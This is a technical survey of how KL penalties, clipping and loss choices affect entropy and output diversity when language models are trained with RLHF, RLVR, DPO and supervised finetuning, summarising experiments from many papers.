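In RLVR, at a β of 0.001, a divergence of 10 nats lowers the reward by 0.01, which a gain of one percentage point in accuracy offsets. At a β of 1, the penalty for the same divergence would be ten times the largest possible reward. Even modest changes can matter. The model in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* did better on a programming benchmark with a KL weight of 0.001 than with either 0 or 0.005.

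The same β can also produce different amounts of drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with identical settings but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. In some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β to reach it. At each step, they computed the percentage by which the KL divergence was above or below the target, limited this error to 20% in either direction, and changed β by a tenth of the limited error. If the target is 8 nats and the policy is at 12, the error is 50%, which is limited to 20%, so β rises by 2% and would double after 35 such steps.

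Holding the divergence at a target is closer to the constraint the Conjecture argument relies on, because it limits drift rather than only penalizing it. But the target of 8 nats over a 24-token continuation was loose. It averages a third of a nat per token, and with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the general bound would then let entropy change by up to 5.1 nats per token on the same text.

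### Penalties with the wrong gradient

A training program can only estimate the KL divergence over whole responses, using the tokens the policy samples. Let w be the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's probability for it. The simple estimate is −log w. Another estimate, w − 1 − log w, is popular because it has the same average but usually varies less from sample to sample.

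Programs also differ in where they put the KL estimate. InstructGPT and the other early recipes used proximal policy optimization (PPO) and subtracted the estimate from the reward. GRPO, an algorithm common in RLVR, adds it to the loss, and software differentiates it automatically.

This looks like a technicality, but it changes what the penalty does. The average of an estimate depends on the policy twice over, since the policy determines both which tokens come up and what the estimate is worth for each of them. Differentiating the estimate in the loss captures only the second effect. Putting it in the reward captures only the first. Shah and colleagues compared the four combinations. For a single next-token distribution, their formulas work out as follows:

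| Estimate | Where it goes | What its average gradient reduces | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log w | Reward | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| −log w | Loss | Nothing | Unstable |
| w − 1 − log w | Reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Collapsed |
| w − 1 − log w | Loss | Forward KL | Stable |

Putting the plain estimate in the loss applies no penalty on average, whatever the value of β, and only adds noise. Tang and Munos used the gradient of this estimate to try to bring a policy closer to its reference in a toy problem with 100 possible outputs, but the divergence grew. The instability that Shah and colleagues saw varied irregularly with β, affecting Qwen2.5-7B at 0.1 and 1, and Llama at every value they tried except 0.1.

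The third row is worse than having no penalty. For the film reviews in the first section, with each review treated as a single output, the reverse KL after training was 0.368 nats and the forward KL was 0.511. The difference is −0.143, whereas it was zero before training, so a program that tries to reduce this quantity pushes the model toward the narrower distribution. If the bad reviews vanish, the forward KL becomes infinite, and the supposed penalty becomes an unlimited bonus. This may be why training broke down. (Collapse in the table refers to that breakdown, and not specifically to a loss of variety.)

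GRPO uses the combination in the last row, which penalises the forward KL instead of the reverse KL that developers intend. The forward KL penalises dropped outputs heavily, which would help preserve entropy, but the program has to sample a token before it can correct its probability. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it one in a million, the token comes up about once in a million draws, with a weight of 500,000 when it does. A batch of a few thousand draws will nearly always miss it, and the penalty then does nothing to raise the token's probability.

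Tang and Munos also point out that adding up token-level penalties in the loss for a whole response ignores each token's effect on later ones. If the first word commits the policy to a topic on which it has drifted far from the reference, training corrects the later words but doesn't teach the policy to avoid the first. They found shortcuts like this in widely used open-source RLHF software and in the pseudocode for GRPO. A third estimate, half the square of log w, is slightly biased but gives the right gradient for a single token when used in the loss.

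How much the errors matter depends on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a β of 0.001. GRPO's combination gave nearly the same trade-off between reward and divergence as the correct token-level gradient, presumably because the two directions of KL are almost equal when the models are close. When they instead trained the model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the two models started much further apart, and GRPO's combination did little to reduce the intended divergence. Shah and colleagues report better results from the correct gradient, both on problems like those in training and in other subjects. They used far higher values of β, which gave errors in the penalty more weight.

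### Dropping the penalty or moving the reference

Some developers have dropped the penalty. DAPO (2025), an influential RLVR recipe from ByteDance, omits it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting model. The argument for a penalty is also weaker in RLVR than in RLHF, because unusual outputs can make a reward model unreliable but not a program that checks answers. According to an RLHF Book lecture, RLVR still uses regularisation, but with different best practices.

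The first premise is false for runs like these. Removing the penalty also differs from making it very small, because only a positive β favours the filtered model over other policies that are always right. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds, in a theoretical model of reasoning, that a policy trained with no KL term collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start.

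Without a penalty, the main restraint in most recipes is clipping, which works like the limit in proximal SFT. If a token earned more reward than expected, the loss stops encouraging increases in its probability once it is 20% more likely than when PPO sampled the current batch. The same limit applies to decreases for tokens that earned less than expected. GRPO and DAPO clip in a similar way. A well-tuned PPO run can sometimes do without a penalty because clipping keeps the policy from changing too fast.

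But clipping limits speed, not distance, because here too the permitted changes compound. InstructGPT's run had 256,000 episodes in batches of 512, or about 500 rounds. At 20% per round, a token could go from one chance in a million to near certainty in 76 of them. (Clipping isn't a strict cap even within a round, since updates for other tokens can still carry a probability past the limit.)

A proportional limit also lets a rare token's probability rise by less than a common token's. In one round, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit to let unlikely tokens gain more probability and to slow the loss of entropy.

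Other developers keep the penalty but update the reference model. ProRL (2025), an Nvidia recipe for very long RLVR runs, periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. This keeps the penalty from stopping progress once the policy has moved a long way, but it also means the penalty no longer counts any earlier drift. If training reached the best policy for the penalized objective before each reset, k rounds at a given β would end at the best policy for β/k under the original reference, just as repeated finetuning on filtered samples does. The measured KL divergence could look small throughout, because each reset returns it to zero.

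### The penalty inside DPO

DPO, the method that trains directly on comparisons, has no penalty term to set or remove, and it doesn't sample from the policy during training. Its connection to the reference comes from the earlier equation for two outputs under the best RLHF policy, rearranged to give

r(a) − r(b) = β · (log[π(a)/ref(a)] − log[π(b)/ref(b)])

DPO treats the right-hand side as the reward difference and trains the policy to predict which response raters preferred. The quantity in brackets, the margin, is how much the policy has raised a's probability relative to b's, compared with the reference. If three quarters of raters prefer a, the reward difference should be log 3, and at a β of 0.1 the ideal margin is 11 nats. A larger margin would imply more agreement than the raters showed and raise the loss. Disagreement in the data therefore stops the policy from moving further.

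Most datasets, however, contain only one judgement per pair. If response a won that comparison, the data show 100% agreement, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2023) points out that when preferences are this certain, the best DPO policy gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of β. A higher β only makes the gradient shrink at a smaller margin. The policy predicts the outcome with 99% confidence at a margin of 46 nats when β is 0.1 and 4.6 nats when β is 1, but the loss doesn't reduce the margin in either case.

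As in supervised finetuning on one response per prompt, a model avoids this extreme only if it generalises or training stops early. Ordinary RLHF is partly protected because its reward model has to fit many comparisons at once and usually learns moderate reward differences, which the KL penalty can counterbalance. Azar and colleagues proposed the IPO loss, which gives the margin a fixed target of 1/(2β), or 5 nats at a β of 0.1, and penalises the policy for missing it in either direction.

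Even with a correct margin, the DPO loss leaves much of the distribution unconstrained. The loss for a pair depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it doesn't change if both responses become a thousand times less likely. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the dataset, where the loss doesn't compare the policy with the reference.

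## Experiments that vary the KL penalty in reinforcement learning

Published recipes differ in model, data, reward and training length, so comparing them reveals little about how the KL penalty affects entropy. A better test is to train the same model several times, changing only the penalty's coefficient β or only its form. Researchers have run such tests for both RLHF and RLVR, and the results conflict.

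### Early RLHF experiments

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with supervised finetuning. They finetuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models to summarise posts or follow instructions, then trained them further with RLHF and a penalty for diverging from the finetuned model. They sampled repeatedly from each model on the same prompt and measured how much the outputs differed in wording, embeddings and logical content. The RLHF models' outputs varied much less than those of the models that had only been finetuned, but the RLHF models did better on prompts unlike those in training.

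The SFT model was both the starting point and the reference, so this experiment is directly relevant to the claim that a KL penalty keeps a policy's entropy close to the reference's. Diversity fell well below the reference's even with the penalty active. Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty, which lowered performance, as they expected, but also lowered the diversity of outputs for a given prompt. This is consistent with the formula for the best policy, because a weaker penalty can let the policy reach high-reward responses that happen to be more varied. It could also happen if training stopped short of the best policy.

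In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how the penalty affects overoptimisation. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimised policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell, while its score from the smaller model kept rising. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty scored higher on the smaller model but no better on the gold model. The penalty worked much like stopping the run early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings.

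They didn't measure entropy, but if the penalty mainly slows the model's drift from the base model, as their result suggests, a penalised run keeps more entropy because it has drifted less. An unpenalised run stopped at the same KL divergence might then keep just as much.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 made the outputs of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, more varied, the opposite of the effect in Kirk and colleagues' sweep. Diversity was the average of four measures, which included repeated phrases and embedding distance. Raising the temperature at which the policy sampled its training responses also increased diversity, but by less. At both values of β, a curiosity bonus, which rewards the policy for reaching unfamiliar text, increased diversity further without lowering the reward model's score.

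The paper cites Kirk and colleagues as having shown that the KL penalty heavily influences the balance between diversity and alignment. That is a fair summary of both sets of results, but it omits that they disagree on the direction of the influence. Two values of β that differ by a factor of 1.5 are also weak evidence of a trend.

### The penalty in RLVR

Researchers often see token-level entropy drop steeply early in RLVR training and stay low, which they call entropy collapse. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) tested several remedies on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to write long chains of reasoning. The tasks were mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following.

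The simplest experiment compared GRPO without a KL penalty to GRPO with a β of 0.0001. Without the penalty, entropy fell sharply and stayed low. The penalty reduced the fall, as did raising the upper clipping limit (as in DAPO) and adding an entropy bonus that switches on when entropy drops below a target. The paper plots these effects but doesn't quantify them. Its final recipe combines the penalty with the higher clipping limit and omits the entropy bonus because it needed careful tuning.

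It is surprising that such a small β had any effect. A divergence of 100 nats per response would lower the reward by only 0.01. In the programming tasks, where the reward was the share of tests passed, the best policy at this β would be e^1000 times as likely to produce a response that passes 60% of the tests as one that passes 50%, if the reference model produced both equally often. That policy would have almost no variety where rewards differ. If the penalty helped, it must have done so by changing the course of training.

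One possible explanation is that GRPO's estimate of the penalty has no upper limit. Even at a β of 0.0001, a token with a probability of 0.5 under the reference model and one in a million under the trained model adds about 50 to the loss before averaging, far more than any reward. The penalty would then be negligible for most tokens and very large for a few. This is also consistent with *Scaling Up RL*, which reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss late in training, sometimes after a sudden spike. The Nvidia team dealt with this by resetting the reference model, as in ProRL.

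Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, were less favourable to the penalty. Across many runs without one, they found that a simple curve linked entropy to performance:

R = −a · e^H + b

Here R is the score on held-out problems, H is token-level entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. As H falls, R rises, reaching a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. The gains in accuracy seemed to come from the loss of entropy. When Cui and colleagues added a KL penalty toward the reference, entropy stabilised, but performance got worse. When they applied the penalty only to the small share of tokens that contributed most to the fall in entropy, the runs kept more entropy and also scored better.

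The two papers agree that a KL penalty can hold up token-level entropy, then, and disagree about whether the model still learns.

On a much simpler task, the penalty usually failed to keep the model's answers varied. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They ran GRPO-style training with several random seeds and with β between 0.001 and 0.03. Choosing evenly would give an entropy of 0.69 nats over the valid answers, but all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which was already the more likely answer under the base model.

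The objective can't explain this, unless the base model already gave one answer nearly every time. Both answers earn the same reward, so the best policy keeps the base model's ratio between them at any β. But the penalty for losing the second answer is so small that random fluctuations in training can easily outweigh it. If the base model chose 1 in 80% of its valid answers, always choosing 1 would add only 0.22 nats to the KL divergence, which at a β of 0.03 reduces the reward by less than 0.007.

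### Other causes of entropy loss

A run with a penalty and a run without one are comparable only if everything else that affects entropy stays the same. The reward is the most obvious influence. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified policy that stores separate probabilities for every prefix. For one common kind of small update, and before any clipping, the change in the entropy of a next-token distribution is proportional to

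−Cov(A, log π)

where A is a token's advantage. Like the covariance term for the best policy, this lowers entropy when the reward favours tokens that are already likely. Cui and colleagues based their selective penalty on a covariance of the same kind.

Rising accuracy can also reduce entropy even if correct responses stay just as varied. Huang and colleagues divided a model's entropy between correct and incorrect responses. Suppose correct responses have an entropy of 50 nats and incorrect ones 200. If accuracy rises from 20% to 80% and nothing else changes, total entropy falls from about 170 nats to 80. Huang and colleagues therefore warn that entropies are comparable only between models of similar accuracy. A penalty that slows learning will keep entropy higher just by keeping accuracy lower.

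Clipping also affects entropy, separately from the KL penalty. The usual upper limit of 20% on increases in a token's probability never affects a token at 0.99, because its probability can't rise that much. The limit mostly keeps rare tokens from becoming common, which lowers entropy. The lower limit raises entropy, mostly by keeping rare tokens from becoming even rarer.

The effect of clipping on entropy depends on how concentrated a language model's predictions are. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Park and colleagues found that one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. When they started from an untrained network, whose predictions were nearly uniform, clipping had no consistent effect and entropy stayed roughly constant.

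One experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on random rewards, which carry no information about which tokens are good, to separate the effect of clipping from that of the reward. Entropy still fell when both clipping limits were 20%. Tightening the upper limit lowered it further, and tightening the lower limit raised it. Entropy moved in the same directions when the loss included a KL term. Random rewards also lowered entropy in Llama and Olmo models.

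A second experiment measured the effect of clipping on a single training step. Park and colleagues made four copies of a partly trained Qwen2.5-3B model and its optimiser state, then gave each copy the same batch of responses with a different clipping rule. Compared with no clipping, the upper limit alone lowered token-level entropy by 0.0016 nats, the lower limit alone raised it by 0.0005, and both together lowered it by about 0.0009. If that last rate stayed constant, 300 such steps would remove 0.28 nats, which is a lot for a model that is nearly certain of most tokens.

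With real mathematics rewards, removing the upper clipping limit again left more entropy than the usual setting, but entropy still fell over the run. It had risen in the same setting under random rewards, so the real reward also lowered entropy, and clipping added to the fall. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times in each setting and measured how often at least one of 32 attempts at a problem was right. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, this was 53.5% with the usual limits and 58.5% without the upper one, with no increase in the KL penalty. Average accuracy per attempt hardly changed (38.0% and 38.2%).

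Sampling temperature is a further complication because it changes which responses the policy learns from. In *Scaling Up RL*, a temperature of 1.2 gave steadier progress than 0.6 both near the start of training and near the end. But a high temperature raised the initial entropy without stopping its decline, so it only delayed entropy collapse. The Nvidia team also tested its finished models at 0.6, with the least likely tokens removed, so a user would see less variety under those settings than the models produced during training.

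Noise in the training signal also affects entropy. Most algorithms subtract an average reward from each response's reward, which makes the updates less erratic. Huang and colleagues trained models with and without this step and found that it consistently reduced the loss of entropy, although both versions eventually earned similar rewards on the training set. They saw the same pattern in a much smaller model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, on school mathematics. Changing both β and how the algorithm calculates advantages in a KL experiment would therefore make it hard to separate their effects.

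### Penalising only the loss of correct answers

The ordinary KL penalty doesn't distinguish between a policy that stops producing some wrong answers and one that stops producing some correct answers. For right-or-wrong rewards, the penalty splits into three parts: the change in accuracy, the change in the mix of correct responses, and the change in the mix of incorrect ones. Only the second part matters if the goal is varied correct answers.

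Huang and colleagues proposed a conditional KL penalty that covers this part alone:

KL(π⁺||ref⁺)

Here π⁺ and ref⁺ are the distributions of the policy and the reference over correct responses. Suppose a model improves from 10% correct to 90% without changing the relative probabilities among its correct responses or among its incorrect ones. The ordinary KL divergence is 1.76 nats, so at a β of 1 the penalty exceeds the 0.8 gain in reward. The conditional KL divergence is zero, so the improvement incurs no penalty.

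To estimate the new penalty, the training program calculates how much more likely each correct response to a prompt has become relative to the reference model. It subtracts the average increase from each, then discourages responses above the average and encourages those below it. Incorrect responses receive no penalty.

Huang and colleagues compared the two penalties by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on the MATH dataset. A strong ordinary penalty preserved entropy but sharply limited the gain in reward. The conditional penalty allowed higher rewards while preserving the entropy of correct responses. In runs of up to 20 passes through the data, a conditional penalty with a β of 1 preserved the mix of correct responses about as well as an ordinary penalty with a β of 0.3, and it produced consistently higher accuracy. The model's total entropy was slightly lower with the conditional penalty,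 as one would expect from a more accurate model.

They also tested how often models could solve a problem when given many attempts. Models trained without a penalty did best on problems similar to the training set but collapsed on Apex2025, which has much harder competition problems. The conditional penalty did better than the ordinary one across these tests. The published settings use a single random seed, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

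The estimate is also weak on hard problems, because it needs at least two correct responses to the same prompt and these runs sampled responses in groups of four. If the model is right 10% of the time, only about 5% of groups contain two or more correct responses. The estimate also grows with the number of correct responses, so the penalty is on average about 46 times as strong on a prompt the model gets right 90% of the time as on one it gets right 10% of the time. Rare solutions to hard problems therefore get the least protection, although losing an approach might matter most there.

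### Changing the weight on entropy, or the reward

Slocum and colleagues tested their separate entropy weight, α, on Mistral-7B-Instruct. They held β at 0.1 and raised α from 0.1 to 1.1, where the starting value is equivalent to ordinary DPO. They trained on fixed comparisons rather than fresh samples from the policy, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the objective than about reinforcement learning.

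They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, measured embedding distance, logical disagreement and variety of content, and plotted each against three measures of quality. In all nine plots, raising α gave a better trade-off than raising the sampling temperature of the DPO model. In six of the nine, it also beat the more refined sampling methods they tried. In one example, the DPO model kept giving the doctor in a story the same name. Sampling at a temperature of 1.4 produced more names but also strings of nonsense, while doubling α produced variety with far fewer errors.

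Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, so more entropy wasn't always better. On the hardest school-mathematics problems, where the model had 128 attempts, a modest increase in α raised the success rate by 10% over DPO and 4% over DPO with a higher temperature. The model with the higher α needed 84 attempts to match DPO's success rate with 128. Raising α also improved calibration on multiple-choice questions, and at higher values the model was better calibrated than the SFT model it started from.

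GX-Chen and colleagues changed the reward instead, cancelling the reference's preference among good outputs. On the task of choosing 1 or 2, this worked well. Many runs learned to give the two answers almost equally often, and they still learned the format. On open-ended conversation, where they trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model, the picture was more mixed:

| Model | Training reward | Variety of word sequences | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
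|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.94 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO (another standard algorithm) | 15.56 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| Changed reward, reverse KL | 15.42 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| Changed reward, forward KL | 15.33 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO increased diversity as measured by word sequences but reduced semantic diversity as measured by embeddings. The changed reward raised the number of distinct kinds of answer, but with standard errors of about 0.25, only the increase under the forward-KL penalty was clear. The changed reward didn't restore semantic diversity under either penalty.

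In a drug-discovery task, the same change helped a chemical language model find more high-scoring molecules (an average of 6,834, compared with 6,569), but the molecules were no more varied in overall structure. Giving rare outputs more probability evidently doesn't always produce more kinds of output.

*UpSkill* (2026) describes a reward, based on mutual information, for producing distinct kinds of response. In one set of runs, the reward ignored correctness, and a KL penalty with a β of 1 kept the model near its starting point. The chance that a Qwen model solved a problem in at least one of several attempts rose from 86.0% to 90.0%, about the same increase as without the penalty. Accuracy on a single attempt rose only slightly, from 53.4% to 55.0%. The reward produced the extra variety in these runs, and the penalty preserved the model's existing ability. The penalty also prevented a collapse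 in performance that was common in unpenalised runs of a distilled reasoning model.

### Why the results differ

The experiments that vary or add an ordinary penalty differ in what they start from and what they count as diversity:

| Experiment | Model and task | β | Measure | With a stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, RLHF | Raised from its usual value | Variety of outputs per prompt | Less variety, lower performance |
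| *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Gemma-2B, RLHF | 0.05 and 0.075 | Average of four diversity measures | More variety |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Distilled Qwen 1.5B, mixed RLVR | 0 and 0.0001 | Token-level entropy | Smaller fall in entropy |
| Cui and colleagues | Base models, RLVR | Penalty added | Token-level entropy | Stable entropy, lower performance |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, choosing 1 or 2 | 0.001 to 0.03 | Entropy over valid answers | Collapse in all but one run |
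| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, mathematics | Several, including 0.3 | Entropy of correct and incorrect responses | More entropy, lower reward |

Different reference models probably explain much of the disagreement between *Scaling Up RL* and Cui and colleagues. *Scaling Up RL* makes this argument, noting that developers who drop the penalty often start from base models that have had no finetuning. Its own reference was a distilled model, which can already reason, so staying near it does less harm. The penalty slowed the loss of the distilled model's entropy, but finetuning had already changed that model, so its entropy may have been quite different from the base model's.

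The contrast with the task of choosing 1 or 2 comes from how entropy is measured. The choice between 1 and 2 can contribute at most 0.69 nats. In a 500-token response, losing all of it would lower average token-level entropy by only 0.0014 nats, too little to notice on a training curve. A KL penalty could therefore hold token-level entropy steady, as in Cui and colleagues' runs, while the model settled on a single final answer. The Nvidia and Cui results don't rule this out.

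Differences in accuracy make the penalty's effect on entropy look larger than it is. In three of the six experiments, the stronger penalty also lowered performance or reward, so part of the extra entropy in the mathematics runs may have come from wrong answers that the model had not yet learned to avoid. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring correct responses separately. They still find that an ordinary penalty preserves variety if it is strong enough, but in their runs a penalty that strong also greatly reduced the reward.

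The opposite results for RLHF are harder to reconcile. Both studies trained a small model against a learned reward and used similar measures of diversity, so neither the task type nor the metric is an obvious explanation. The models, reward models and ranges of β differed. Comparing runs at equal reward, with several random seeds for each β, would show whether the direction of the effect depends on the model or whether one of the results is noise.

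## Experiments on output diversity under supervised finetuning

Results for supervised finetuning conflict less than those for RLHF. In almost every comparison, supervised finetuning alone made a model's answers more alike. The size of the effect depends on the model, the prompts and the measure of diversity, and the best-controlled experiment suggests that the finetuning data is the main cause.

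### How much variety a model loses

In the widest comparison, Klypa and Cherednichenko finetuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with example answers, and sampled several responses to each test prompt. They then computed Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the responses share more words and phrases, and so are less varied.

| Model | Stories, before SFT | Stories, after | Short instructions, before SFT | Short instructions, after |
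|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |

The one exception, Qwen-3-8B on stories, is weak evidence about base models because its developers had already trained it beyond pretraining. It kept reasoning step by step even when the prompt didn't call for it.

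Some of the lost variety probably came from bad writing. A judge model scored OLMo's stories 3.7 out of 5 before finetuning and 4.8 after, and rambling texts tend to share few phrases with each other. But a model can improve without losing variety. When Klypa and Cherednichenko finetuned OLMo on the same data with a modified loss called TOFU, its stories scored 4.6 for quality and were slightly more varied than the base model's, with a Self-BLEU of 11.9. On short instructions, TOFU prevented about three quarters of the rise in Self-BLEU seen with ordinary finetuning.

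Li, Chen and colleagues found a much smaller loss of diversity in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it for three epochs on about 61,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses by several language models, and sampled 32 answers to each of 100 questions. Self-BLEU rose from 26.4 to 28.9, and the average embedding distance between answers fell by 2%. The rise in Self-BLEU is less than a tenth of the rise the table shows for the same model on short instructions, though they call the reduction in diversity significant.

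Prompting probably explains part of the gap. Li, Chen and colleagues gave the pretrained model five worked examples before each question, and they acknowledge this restricts what it writes. The dataset is a weaker explanation, because Klypa and Cherednichenko also experimented with UltraFeedback and report that the loss of diversity holds across datasets.

Self-BLEU compares wording, so it can miss that a model is telling the same story in different words. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, measured content instead. They pretrained three models themselves, which rules out hidden earlier finetuning, then finetuned each for one epoch on Tülu 3, a public instruction dataset. Each model wrote many stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled every story on eight attributes, such as its location, its genre and the main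 character's name, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels.

| Model size (parameters) | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

Ordinary finetuning lowered the score by 17% to 22%. Springer and colleagues conclude that larger models lose more variety, but the results for these three models support that only loosely, since the middle-sized one lost the most. The last column is for a method that protects the model's choice of content.

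### Narrow data and close fit

A finetuned model could lose variety by memorising single responses or by accurately learning data that are less varied than its own earlier outputs. More training data should reduce the first problem, because a large dataset is harder to memorise, but worsen the second, because the model learns the narrow distribution more accurately. Springer and colleagues found that adding finetuning examples reduced variety. Across different hyperparameters, training lengths and dataset sizes, the models that best predicted held-out finetuning data also wrote the least varied stories. This favours the second explanation, at least for single-epoch runs. It also means that stopping when held-out loss is lowest, which protects against memorisation, doesn't prevent the loss of variety caused by narrow data.

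They tested this directly with SimpleStories, a set of 2 million synthetic stories labeled by topic and persona. They built finetuning sets of about 200,000 stories each, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics, which gave topic entropies of 1.61, 2.64 or 3.87 nats. They built similar sets with 8, 12 or 23 personas. They then finetuned their 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set and had a judge label the stories that the finetuned models wrote.

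Models finetuned on lower-entropy data produced lower-entropy outputs. None of the ordinary finetuning runs had a KL penalty, and all the finetuning sets were about the same size, so neither factor can explain why output entropy differed between runs. Without the penalty, the model could lose entropy, and the data determined how much it lost.

The experiment is simpler than most real finetuning because each synthetic story has one label from a short list, so topic entropy is easy to control and measure. A real dataset is narrow in many ways at once, including tone, length and typical openings, and developers seldom measure any of these.

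### Changing the loss

Some researchers keep the data and change the loss so that the model becomes less confident. Li, Chen and colleagues did this with GEM, whose optimum is a flattened copy of the data distribution. On held-out UltraFeedback examples, token-level entropy was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with the ordinary loss. Adding random noise to the model's inputs during training, a common way to reduce overfitting, gave 0.43. All three figures are for finetuned models, so they don't show how much entropy the base model had.

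GEM's extra entropy helped when the model had many attempts. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share solved at least once in 100 attempts rose from 75.5% to 82.5%, while the single-attempt success rate barely changed (32.7% and 32.6%). In conversation, when a reward model picked the best of 32 answers, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 47.3% to 50.4%. GEM also reduced forgetting. The average score on six standard benchmarks fell 0.3 points from the pretrained model's, compared with 1.5 points under the ordinary loss.

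Li, Chen and colleagues found that a plain entropy bonus, though simpler than GEM, made the model insert fragments of unrelated words and code into otherwise sensible answers. The bonus raises the probabilities of all unlikely tokens, most of which are nonsense in any given context. GEM avoids this because it reduces how strongly training pushes down alternatives that are already plausible under the model, instead of rewarding a uniform distribution.

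The evidence on GEM in mathematics is mixed. GEM raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 49.7% to 51.3% when the model always chose its most likely token. But Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, found that GEM gave lower average accuracy than the ordinary loss on eight mathematics benchmarks for both models they trained. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averaged 40.9% with GEM and 43.3% with the ordinary loss.

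TOFU combines GEM with extra weight on tokens that the model predicts poorly, so that rare patterns in the data have more influence. On GSM8K, TOFU raised the share of problems that Qwen-2.5-Math-7B solved at least once from 81.7% to 88.0%, but lowered its average success rate, which matters more to a user who wants a single answer, from 60.1% to 46.8%. Klypa and Cherednichenko describe average success as stagnant or slightly lower with TOFU, which fits most of their results but not this one.

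Training with λ-PR, a loss that ignores some of the examples a model has already learned well, produced by far the most varied text, with Self-BLEU at or below 5 for every model. But the text mostly scored between 2 and 3 out of 5 for quality, so much of the variety was of little use.

### Training on the model's own samples

None of these losses measures distance from the base model, but a model finetuned on its own samples can still stay close to it, as one did in *RL's Razor*.

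The reason is how often each answer appears in training. *RL's Razor* uses a digit task in which any even digit is correct for an image of an even digit. Suppose the starting model gives the five even digits probabilities of 0.40, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, and each odd digit 0.10. If it trains on its own correct samples, the most common even digit appears 40 times as often as either of the rarest. The wrong answers disappear, and the correct ones keep their proportions. An outside dataset could use one of the rarest digits as the label for every image, and the model's probabilities would have to change much more to match it.

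However, staying close to the starting model is different from preserving its entropy. All four finetuned models below always answer correctly. The starting model has an entropy of 1.86 nats.

| Finetuned model | KL from the starting model (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Even digits in their original proportions | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Always the most common even digit | 0.92 | 0 |
| All five even digits equally often | 1.72 | 1.61 |
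| Always one of the two rarest even digits | 4.61 | 0 |

Training a model on its own samples produces the model in the first row. The model in the second row is only 0.22 nats further away and has no variety, so random fluctuations over many rounds of training can produce it. The model in the third row keeps the most entropy, but training is unlikely to produce it without outside labels. Choosing the closer model would mean choosing the second row over the third.

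A method called DFT shows how these two goals can come apart in practice. It uses a fixed dataset but scales each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.8 then has 80 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.01, much as it would if the model were learning from its own samples. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, found that DFT changed the parameters of two Qwen3 models much less than ordinary finetuning did. (Parameter change is only a rough guide to KL divergence.)

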